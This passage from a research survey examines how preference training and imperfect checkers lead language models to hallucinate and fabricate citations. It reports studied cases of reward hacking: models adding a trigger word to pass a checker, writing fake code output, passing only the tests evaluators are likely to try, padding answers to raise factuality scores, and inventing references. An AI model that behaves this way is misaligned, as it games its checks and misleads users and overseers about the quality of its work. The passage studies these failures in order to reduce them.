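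The pursued score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. If k is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain from reinforcement learning followed

gain = k(a − b ln k)

where a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula the gain peaks at k = exp(a/b − 1) and has vanished completely at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

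Random noise can't easily explain the fall in the true score. If the measured score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any measured gain is real, so the true score should keep rising, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.

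In their experiments, penalising divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. A higher β can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak but doesn't raise the peak. Dropping the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same formula fitted DPO-type training, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true score.

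These curves leave out rater errors, because Gao and colleagues defined the large model's choices as correct. With human raters, the score they call true would measure the raters' approval, and factual accuracy could peak earlier than approval or never rise at all.

More data helps only to a limited extent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the policy can move far enough. By that rule, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the gain by only about 22%. The same rule holds when labels contain random noise, though the gain can be smaller. Their theory doesn't cover raters who share a bias, and more comparisons from such raters would only teach the model that bias more precisely.

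### When noise does little harm

Several recent studies have found that models can learn well from surprisingly unreliable rewards. Most of them concern mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer and its verdict serves as the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this kind of training when the checker makes random mistakes. The direction of learning depends on the share of correct answers that the checker rewards minus the share of wrong answers that it rewards:

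(1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f

If d is larger than f, correct answers become more common, and noise affects only how quickly this happens. If the two are equal, the model drifts, and if f is larger, it gets worse. A checker that catches only 30% of wrong answers (d) and rejects 10% of right ones (f) would still teach the model to answer correctly. Rad and colleagues confirmed the predicted turning point by adding artificial noise to a programming task.

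Lv and colleagues reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of the questions in an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

It also doesn't carry over well to hallucination, because these tasks give no credit for abstaining. Suppose a rater reverses 40% of verdicts at random and λ is 3. A true claim earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points on average, and a false one earns −1.4. True claims still score higher than false ones, as Rad and colleagues' rule predicts, but abstaining beats both. If the rater misses most errors and raises few false alarms, guessing beats abstaining. Having d above f is therefore enough to make a model prefer a true answer it can find,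 but not to teach it when to say "I don't know".

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately flawed checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did consistently rejecting correct answers in one format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

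The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it would harm training. In one version, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, much as a rater might accept a reference with the wrong year. The model soon learned to give approximate answers, and progress stalled. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse result, apparently because it pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

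Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how often the model already produced the rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern were usually right. Both factors are unfavourable for invented references, because models produce them readily and they are false by definition.

Developers can correct for a checker's mistakes if they know its error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes estimating how often a strict rule rejects correct answers by having a small language model review some of the rejections. But such corrections assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass the checker. In another experiment in the survey, the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, and the correction failed even with the true error rates. The errors that raters miss probably resemble these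 labels, because a reference that a model rates as plausible tends to look plausible to people too.

### Can a model become more truthful than its raters?

A model could become more truthful than its raters if their errors cancel out. Suppose nine raters independently judge the same fabricated citation. If each has a 70% chance of spotting it, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but if each has only a 30% chance, that falls to about 10%. A reward model that pools many judgements works in much the same way, so it can be more reliable than a single rater on errors that most raters catch and less reliable on errors that most of them miss.

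The experiment with 40% of verdicts reversed supports the optimistic half of this argument. The checker was right on 60% of the questions, and the trained model answered 72% of the test correctly. These are different measures, and some of the model's score may be due to the base model, which came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

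A model may also have knowledge that its raters lack. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that bad feedback can leave much of this knowledge intact while training the model not to report it. Some researchers have tried to use such knowledge directly, by having a model answer a question many times and rewarding the most common answer. In one study in the survey, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers varied so much that they usually went unrewarded, even when the majority answer was also wrong. The model's score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

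Longer training on larger sets of questions tends to undo this. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The model had become more consistent without becoming more accurate. For references, this method should discourage inventions that change between attempts, but it would reinforce stable ones, like the textbook that GPT-4 invented and credited to the same two real authors every time.

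The third possibility is that honesty spreads from claims that raters can check to claims that they can't. Kang and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since their models stated fewer false facts about people and films that hadn't come up in training. For this to work on claims that raters can't check, the model has to learn a general rule, such as "leave out what you are unsure of". If the model can predict which claims raters will check, it can get more reward by applying that rule only to those claims.

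In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward covered only the two easiest tests for each problem, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test that an evaluator tried. Training had improved the programs mainly on the tests that evaluators were likely to try. The cut-off problem descriptions may have contributed, though they don't explain why the programs did so well on simple tests in particular.

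Occasional reliable checks could make this strategy less rewarding if their timing is unpredictable. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to get stalled models improving again, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Hallucination may need more frequent checks. Suppose ordinary raters catch 20% of inventions and λ is 3, so the model always does better by guessing. Checking a random tenth of answers perfectly would raise the overall detection rate to 28%, but the confidence threshold for answering to only 0.11. Checking half of them would raise the threshold to 0.58.

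Choosing what to check may matter as much as checking more. In one of the studies of models that learn from their own majority answers, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

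## Why do models trained on preferences still invent citations?

Raters seldom look references up, so a model has to learn to be honest about them mostly by generalising from claims that raters do check. There is little sign that this happens by itself. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, followed three open models from base model to final release. The final versions gave answers with invented citations four to fifteen times as often as the base models, mainly because training had taught them to cite. It is less clear how much of the increase came from rewarding answers that look well sourced.

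### Why references are a hard case

An invented reference can consist almost entirely of real parts. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. The model cited *RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making*, by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. The paper doesn't exist, but the journal's name, the opening of the title and some of the authors' names come from real publications.

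Automatic lookups often can't determine whether a citation is real. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), software could not resolve 36–61% of citations under nearly all the conditions tested. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found 16 fabricated and 4 real, but could not classify the other 15.

Models also store little information about most papers. Niimi had GPT-4.1 list five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely right, 68 referred to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which roughly indicates how often the paper appears in training text. Recall started to improve markedly at around 90 citations, which most papers never reach, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. This fits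 Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Models often get part of a reference right and make up the rest. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that, among generated references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, 97% had the right journal but only 52% had the right author list. The wrong lists usually had the correct first author and made-up co-authors. A rater who checks only that the paper exists would also reward references with made-up co-authors.

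### How often models invent references

Fabrication rates vary so much with the task that they are hard to compare over time. The usual baseline is Walters and Wilder's 2023 study. As *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* summarises it, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, asked the same two models for influential papers on 25 psychology topics and found much lower rates, 36% and 5%. Agrawal and colleagues found a rate of 47% for GPT-4 on computer science topics.

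Some of the difference comes from how researchers count hallucinations. Lehr and colleagues left out references that the model had flagged as possibly fictional, which aren't strictly hallucinations. With those included, 23% of GPT-4's references were fictional, but GPT-4 had flagged 84% of the fictional ones, compared with 12% for GPT-3.5.

The table shows the 2023 baseline alongside larger tests from 2026. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested models that can search the web, including deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. It counted web addresses that apparently never existed, so its figures can't be compared directly with the others.

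| Test | Models | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, no search | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder, no search | GPT-4 | 18% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, no search | Ten models | 9–24%, or 11–57% with strict matching |
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, no search | 26 models | 10–98% |
| The same biomedical test, no search | The five models first released in 2026 | 35% overall |
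| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, with search | Eight search-equipped models | 4.8% of web addresses |
| The same test of web addresses, with search | Two deep research agents | 10.7% of web addresses |

The ten-model audit is better known for its strict range, in which the share of citations that failed strict matching ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A search-equipped model checked 75 of the citations that had narrowly failed and found that 71 were real, so the looser range is probably closer to the truth for those citations. However, the audit's totals seem to include an easier task, in which models chose papers from a supplied list. When models had to recall papers unaided, 74% of the recent ones and 55% of the classics failed strict matching, compared with 42% of citations overall.

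The 35% for 2026 models doesn't mean models have got worse since GPT-4, because the biomedical test was harder. It asked for the one reference missing from a specific passage, rather than for papers on a broad topic. For 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers had removed was itself a fabrication, so some of those passages may have had no suitable source.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in that test, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0% of its references and supplied a real paper with a working identifier 77% of the time. Per hundred requests, Opus 4.8 therefore gave about three fewer fakes than Sonnet 4.5, but at least 39 fewer real papers with working identifiers. The two models may have been given somewhat different passages, but this looks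 like a poor trade unless a fake does a great deal of harm. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of requests.

Web search reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. Apparently, 13.3% of the web addresses from Google's deep research agent never existed, against 3.5% for OpenAI's. The researchers suspect that an agent can blend the addresses of pages it has retrieved into a plausible new one. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 web search and vague descriptions of 104 papers. It returned false details in 6.7% of cases, for example by changing the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* classed 7.1% of 2,736 orthopaedic references from the default version of ChatGPT-5 as fabricated.

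Models still misattribute claims when they use search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents and found that the more they searched, the less often the cited pages supported their claims, even though surface measures of citation quality stayed stable.

### From base model to final release

None of these tests shows what preference training contributes, because they compare different models. Naboulsi instead compared checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at successive stages of training. The models were OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and two sizes of Tülu 3, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Each had four checkpoints: the base model, the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, and the final release. For Tülu 3, the last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

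Naboulsi preregistered the hypotheses and analysis and wrote 900 questions, divided equally between US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi confirmed that no correct citation existed for the last group by searching several databases for anything similar.

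The obscure questions were meant to separate two explanations. If models invent citations only because they lack knowledge, they should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, since they can rarely supply a real citation for either. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, fabrication should rise fastest on the obscure questions, where a real source exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest.

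Each checkpoint answered every question under four different prompts, giving 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer that cited nothing counted as honest. On obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The table covers all three types of question, and the second row for each model shows fabricated answers as a share of answers with citations, calculated from Naboulsi's totals.

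| Model | Fabricated answers as a share of | Base | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13B | All answers | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Answers with a citation | 62% | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | All answers | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | Answers with a citation | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | All answers | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
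| Tülu 3, 70B | Answers with a citation | 48% | 42% | 48% | 48% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 60–70% of the rise. DPO, the preference stage, added another 12 to 16 percentage points, and the final stage changed almost nothing. That last result is unsurprising for Tülu 3, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the references. Similarly, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 scored at expert level on an orthopaedic exam but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, including some that accompanied correct answers.

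The second row for each model changes the picture. Training raised the share of answers that cited something from 5–21% in the base models to 76–84% in the final releases. In OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, citing answers were about as likely to contain a fake at the end of training as at the start. Only the smaller Tülu 3 became clearly more likely to include a fake when it cited. The comparison is rough because base models cite so seldom and may do so on different questions.

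The absolute rates are also uncertain. Naboulsi used database lookups and then a language model with web search to decide which citations were real. In a sample that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, 80% of the citations that the language model called fabricated were fabricated, and the whole procedure caught 78% of the fabrications. A correction made before the main analysis raised the final rate on obscure questions from 49.8% to 56.7%. The rise in fabrication is too large for such errors to explain, but its exact size depends on them.

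### Asking for sources, and allowing doubt

The four prompts show how much a model's behaviour can change without further training. Asking the post-trained models for at least two academic citations raised their fabrication rate from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long, detailed answer without mentioning sources raised it to only 45%, so length can't explain most of the effect. The citation request lowered the rate in the three base models from 9% to under 1%, because they mostly stopped citing.

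The request increased fabrication even on questions about well-known works, where models should have been able to cite a real source. Across base and post-trained models combined, the rate rose from 16% to 45%. A model may cite one relevant paper correctly and invent a second to reach the requested number. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found a similar effect in cardiology. None of the tools invented a reference in lists of up to ten, but when the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh place.

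Another prompt told the models to say so plainly if they weren't certain that a source existed. This cut the share of answers that cited anything from 68% to 32%. Fabrication fell from 55% to 14% on unanswerable questions, from 29% to 8% on obscure ones, and from 16% to 11% on well-known ones. The models could evidently withhold citations much more often than they did by default, though the effect varied greatly between checkpoints. Naboulsi doesn't report how many correct citations the models withheld.

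### A judge that counts citations

To see what a carelessly designed reward might favour, Naboulsi built a simple automatic judge. It used only the number of citations in an answer, whether they followed a standard format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The judge was trained on Tülu 3 answers and then compared answers from the OLMo 2 base model with answers from the final release. It preferred the final release in 86% of pairs.

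Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the judge chose the final release only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. So the experiment doesn't support the idea that convincing scholarly detail fooled the judge.

The judge is weak evidence about real training because it didn't learn from human raters' choices. It shows that a reward for citing more would favour post-trained models, but not that any developer's reward model works this way. The votes on Search Arena are better evidence of what people reward, and there irrelevant citations were associated with about as large an advantage as relevant ones.

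### Is there a signal that a citation is fake?

Naboulsi also tested whether a model's internal activity differs between real and invented citations. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on that activity, learned to separate true from false general statements in the smaller Tülu 3 with an AUC of 0.947. It scored only 0.434 on the model's own citations, no better than chance. A second probe, trained on citations and tested on citations from different questions, reached 0.886.

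This result goes a little further than Agrawal and colleagues' method of questioning the model afterwards, because Naboulsi read the model's activity at the citation itself. However, the probe averaged that activity over the whole citation, so the signal may appear only once the model has written most of it. That would be too late to prevent the citation unless the model could delete it.

The probe may also be detecting how fake citations are written rather than the model's internal uncertainty. In the ten-model audit, a classifier given only the text of each citation reached an AUC of 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models it hadn't been trained on. Citations classed as hallucinated listed slightly fewer authors, and 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of verified ones. The audit's strict matching put many real papers in the hallucinated group, so the classifier partly learned to spot inexact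 references. A reward model could use the same clues without looking anything up, but a policy trained against it could learn to add "et al." to fabricated citations.

### Missing knowledge, rewards and obedience

A model's lack of knowledge explains why a citation is false much better than it explains why the model offers one. All of a model's checkpoints come from the same base model, and post-training is unlikely to have removed much of what it knew about the literature. Yet the final checkpoints fabricated citations far more often than earlier ones, and adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed the model to express doubt greatly reduced fabrication.

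Naboulsi mainly asked whether the models were reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. The increase after DPO fits this explanation, but most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference feedback. Schulman's account, in which imitation teaches models to guess, fits that earlier rise better.

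Naboulsi also did not find the predicted extra rise on obscure questions. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated extra rise became slightly negative. This is weaker evidence against the reward explanation than it seems, because a rater who never looks anything up will reward a fabricated citation equally on well-known, obscure and unanswerable questions, which should produce a broad rise like the one Naboulsi found.

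Instruction-following could also explain much of the pattern. Post-training teaches models to do as users ask, and a model that tries to supply two citations without knowing two will invent at least one. Controlling for length doesn't rule this out. One of the three added checkpoints, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated more when asked for citations (72%, up from 48%). Naboulsi couldn't explain why it behaved like a post-trained model.

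The reward and instruction-following explanations overlap, because raters tend to reward answers that do what the user asked. Separating them requires changing the reward, but Naboulsi only compared checkpoints that others had already trained. A direct test would train two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same comparisons, with raters looking up every reference for one copy and none for the other. Training against a citation database comes close to this.

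The results may not apply to frontier models, since Naboulsi tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 readily declines, which is very different from these models' default behaviour, and the study does not show which part of Claude's training produced this.

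## Can search tools and automatic checkers catch what raters miss?

Developers can help raters find errors or have a program do the checking. Either change can raise the detection rate d, but it can also raise the false-alarm rate f, because search results, AI critics and fact-checking programs are all sometimes wrong.

### Helping the rater

Web access does little if raters don't use it. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia but still caught at most about a fifth of the errors. Giving people the evidence works better. In Si and colleagues' study, Wikipedia passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73%. A more ambitious approach is to have a second model critique the answer in writing.

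In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. Raters who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. When people had written summaries to mislead, assisted raters found the intended flaw 50% more often.

The value of such a gain depends on how many false claims the raters already catch. With a penalty λ of 3, a model trained by raters who catch 20% of false claims does best by always guessing. If they catch 30%, the confidence threshold for answering rises to only 0.17. The same proportional gain from 50% to 75% raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.67. The result for summaries may not carry over to false claims in general, because the flaws included omissions, such as failing to mention that a story takes place in a video game, and the raters could consult the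 original text.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to find bugs in code. So that they would know where the errors were, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

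CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training answers that raters had called flawless, and most of those answers did not involve code. This is fairly direct evidence that an AI critic can catch errors that raters miss in real preference data.

But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques tended to contain more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers could adjust the balance by sampling 28 critiques, adding a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every problem it raised, and picking the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus raises both detection (d) and false alarms (f). Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

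A critic has more difficulty checking references than code. Without search, it has to rely on memory, which is poor for most papers, and raters may believe it when it labels a real paper fake. In Si and colleagues' study, people accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdicts about two thirds of the time. OpenAI's method of planting errors would work well for references, though. A developer could insert invented references into otherwise sound answers and count how many the raters catch, with and without a critic. Existing studies lack a detection rate for fabricated citations, and this test would provide one.

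### Letting a checker choose the better answer

A factuality checker can also replace the rater altogether. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set out a recipe that later researchers have adapted in many ways:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the model.
2. Have another model split each answer into short claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
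3. Check every claim against a source. Tian and colleagues used FActScore and Wikipedia.
4. Score each answer by the share of its claims that the source supports.
5. For each pair of answers with different scores, mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, then train on the pairs with DPO.

The training set had ten biographies for each of 296 people. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the set provided up to 13,320 pairs. In an earlier study that Tian and colleagues cite, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check each biography, and each check cost about $4. At that rate, checking all 2,960 training biographies by hand would have taken roughly 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

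Tian and colleagues compared their checker-trained Llama 2 7B with Meta's chat version, which was trained on ordinary human preferences. The checker-trained version averaged fewer false claims per biography (2.0 against 6.4) but also fewer true ones (17.1 against 19.0). On medical questions, it made fewer false claims (3.5 against 5.5) and more true ones (12.5 against 9.6). The comparison somewhat favours the checker, because Tian and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of question, while Meta's training covered requests of every kind.

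In this recipe, the preferred answer has a smaller share of errors than the rejected one but may still contain many, and DPO raises the probability of those errors too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the true sentences in preferred answers and the false sentences in rejected ones. The checker can also be wrong about which answer is better. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) therefore builds its pairs from several checkers, which should help when the checkers make different mistakes.

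A database can supply the right answer as well as a verdict, which gives a model much more information about a fact it doesn't know. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers from a database of facts with wrong answers to which the base model gave high probability. Training Qwen3-8B on these pairs alone with DPO raised its accuracy from 24.0% to 38.5% on one set of questions but lowered it from 16.3% to 13.1% on PopQA, a quiz with many obscure facts. Adding ordinary text prediction on the correct facts brought accuracy to nearly 50% on both. Preference pairs alone therefore seem an unreliable way to add knowledge, even when they contain the right answer.

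### Correcting preferences that reward errors

Discarding human preferences loses what raters are good at, such as judging whether an answer is clear and useful. F-DPO, a variant of DPO, keeps the original preferences unless the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, in which case it swaps the two. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a public collection of preference pairs, judged partly by people and partly by models, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated.

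F-DPO also gives extra weight to pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. It subtracts a fixed margin from the gap between the answers' implied scores, so the training signal stays strong long after the model starts to favour the factual answer.

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models tested. In Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. Ordinary DPO with the misordered pairs swapped brought it down to 17.6%, so those pairs probably caused the increase. The full method lowered it to 8.2%. The largest fall was in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%, while the smallest Gemma model's rate rose slightly, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

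The size of these gains is doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. Its labelling instructions included vague, incomplete and unverifiable answers as hallucinations, as well as false ones. It also mixed ethics into its factuality grades, giving a playful guide to divorcing without lawyers 1 out of 10 on the grounds that it encouraged illegal behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusals.

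On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, the gains mostly disappeared, and Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was higher after F-DPO (3.0% against 1.7%). Most models already had low hallucination rates on these requests, so they had little room to improve. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives better evidence because it doesn't need GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5% after F-DPO, but fell to 47.2% after ordinary DPO.

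### Checking new answers during training

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. An automatic checker can provide a partial one if it is fast enough to look up the claims in each new answer during training.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RLFH. The model in training splits its own answer into statements, compares each statement with Wikipedia passages and rates how informative it is. RLFH then attaches a reward to the words that express each statement, so a true statement isn't penalised for a false one in the same answer.

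More precise rewards improved factuality more. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an average factuality score of 63.9% over three sets of questions. Training raised it to 64.7% with a single reward for the whole answer, 66.9% with a reward for each sentence and 68.6% with a reward for each statement. The recipe from Tian and colleagues reached only 64.5% on the same model. RLFH's absolute gains were still modest. In biographies, false statements fell from about 12.5 to 11.0, and the share of requests the model answered fell from 84% to 79%.

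Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead gave each answer an all-or-nothing reward. A checker compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the model earns 1 point if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table compares this method with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The last column shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judging model compares answers with those of a reference model.

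| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Imitating its own most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by a checker | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| RL, reward from a model judging overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| RL, reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
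| RL, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

In the fourth row, training with an AI rater that judged general quality made long answers less accurate, even though the rater could recognise some errors. Correcting the factual error in one example raised the score it gave by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Replacing human raters with a model therefore doesn't help much unless the model checks facts and gives accuracy enough weight.

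Like penalties in general, the all-or-nothing reward worked almost entirely by teaching the model when to leave things out, and the model gained very few new facts. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). When the model had to guess on every PopQA question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

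Saying "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so this reward gives it the same point as a correct answer. That makes λ infinite, and only β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, keeps the trained model answering questions. When β was too low, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

The success of this all-or-nothing reward seems to conflict with RLFH's evidence for scoring each statement separately, but the two studies used different checkers and rewards, so they don't settle which approach is better. Scoring each statement penalises the specific ones that are wrong, while an all-or-nothing score gives the model no partial credit for padding an answer with true statements that are easy to make.

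### How models game a factuality score

Qwen3-8B's win rate fell by more than 12 points when it was trained with the share of supported claims as its reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe how a model can raise this score without giving a better answer. It can make fewer claims, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty, or it can add correct facts that don't address the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model's answer during training identified him as an immigration attorney, then filled the remaining space with correct facts about immigration law.

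Their solution was a reward with three parts:

reward = true claims / (all claims + 1) + a × log(1 + true claims) + b × relevance

Relevance is 1 if a judging model rates the new answer above the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b control how much detail and relevance count. The "+ 1" in the first part already discourages very short answers, because a single true claim scores 0.5 while ten score 0.91. The researchers tried several combinations of weights on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the win rate is against the original model, so 50% means no change in quality.

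| What the reward included | Share of claims true | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
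| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at the checker's figures would choose the reward for accuracy and detail, which produced the most accurate claims but the worst answers. Adding relevance to the accuracy reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised answer quality by more than it had fallen. Rewarding accuracy alone didn't make answers less detailed in this test, perhaps because of the "+ 1".

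DPO on pairs chosen by the checker reached almost the same accuracy (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%. The researchers had kept the two answers in each pair to similar lengths, so matching length was not enough to protect quality.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for the checker in training and in the final test, but both checkers used VeriScore, a method that checks claims against Google results. They did no human fact-checking because they considered it too expensive. If the policy learned to exploit a weakness in VeriScore during training, the same weakness could have inflated the final scores.

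### Looking references up in a database

Checking whether a paper exists is much simpler than checking whether a paragraph is accurate. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly works, and Goyal used the results directly as a reward.

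If V references are valid, I are invalid and N is their total, the reward is

reward = (V − 2I)/N − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

and an answer with no references gets −1. Leaving aside the small charge for uncited sentences, the reward depends only on the share v of references that are valid:

v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2

An answer scores −2 if all its references are fake and 1 if they are all real. It scores higher than an answer with no references when more than a third of its references are real, and its score is positive when more than two thirds are.

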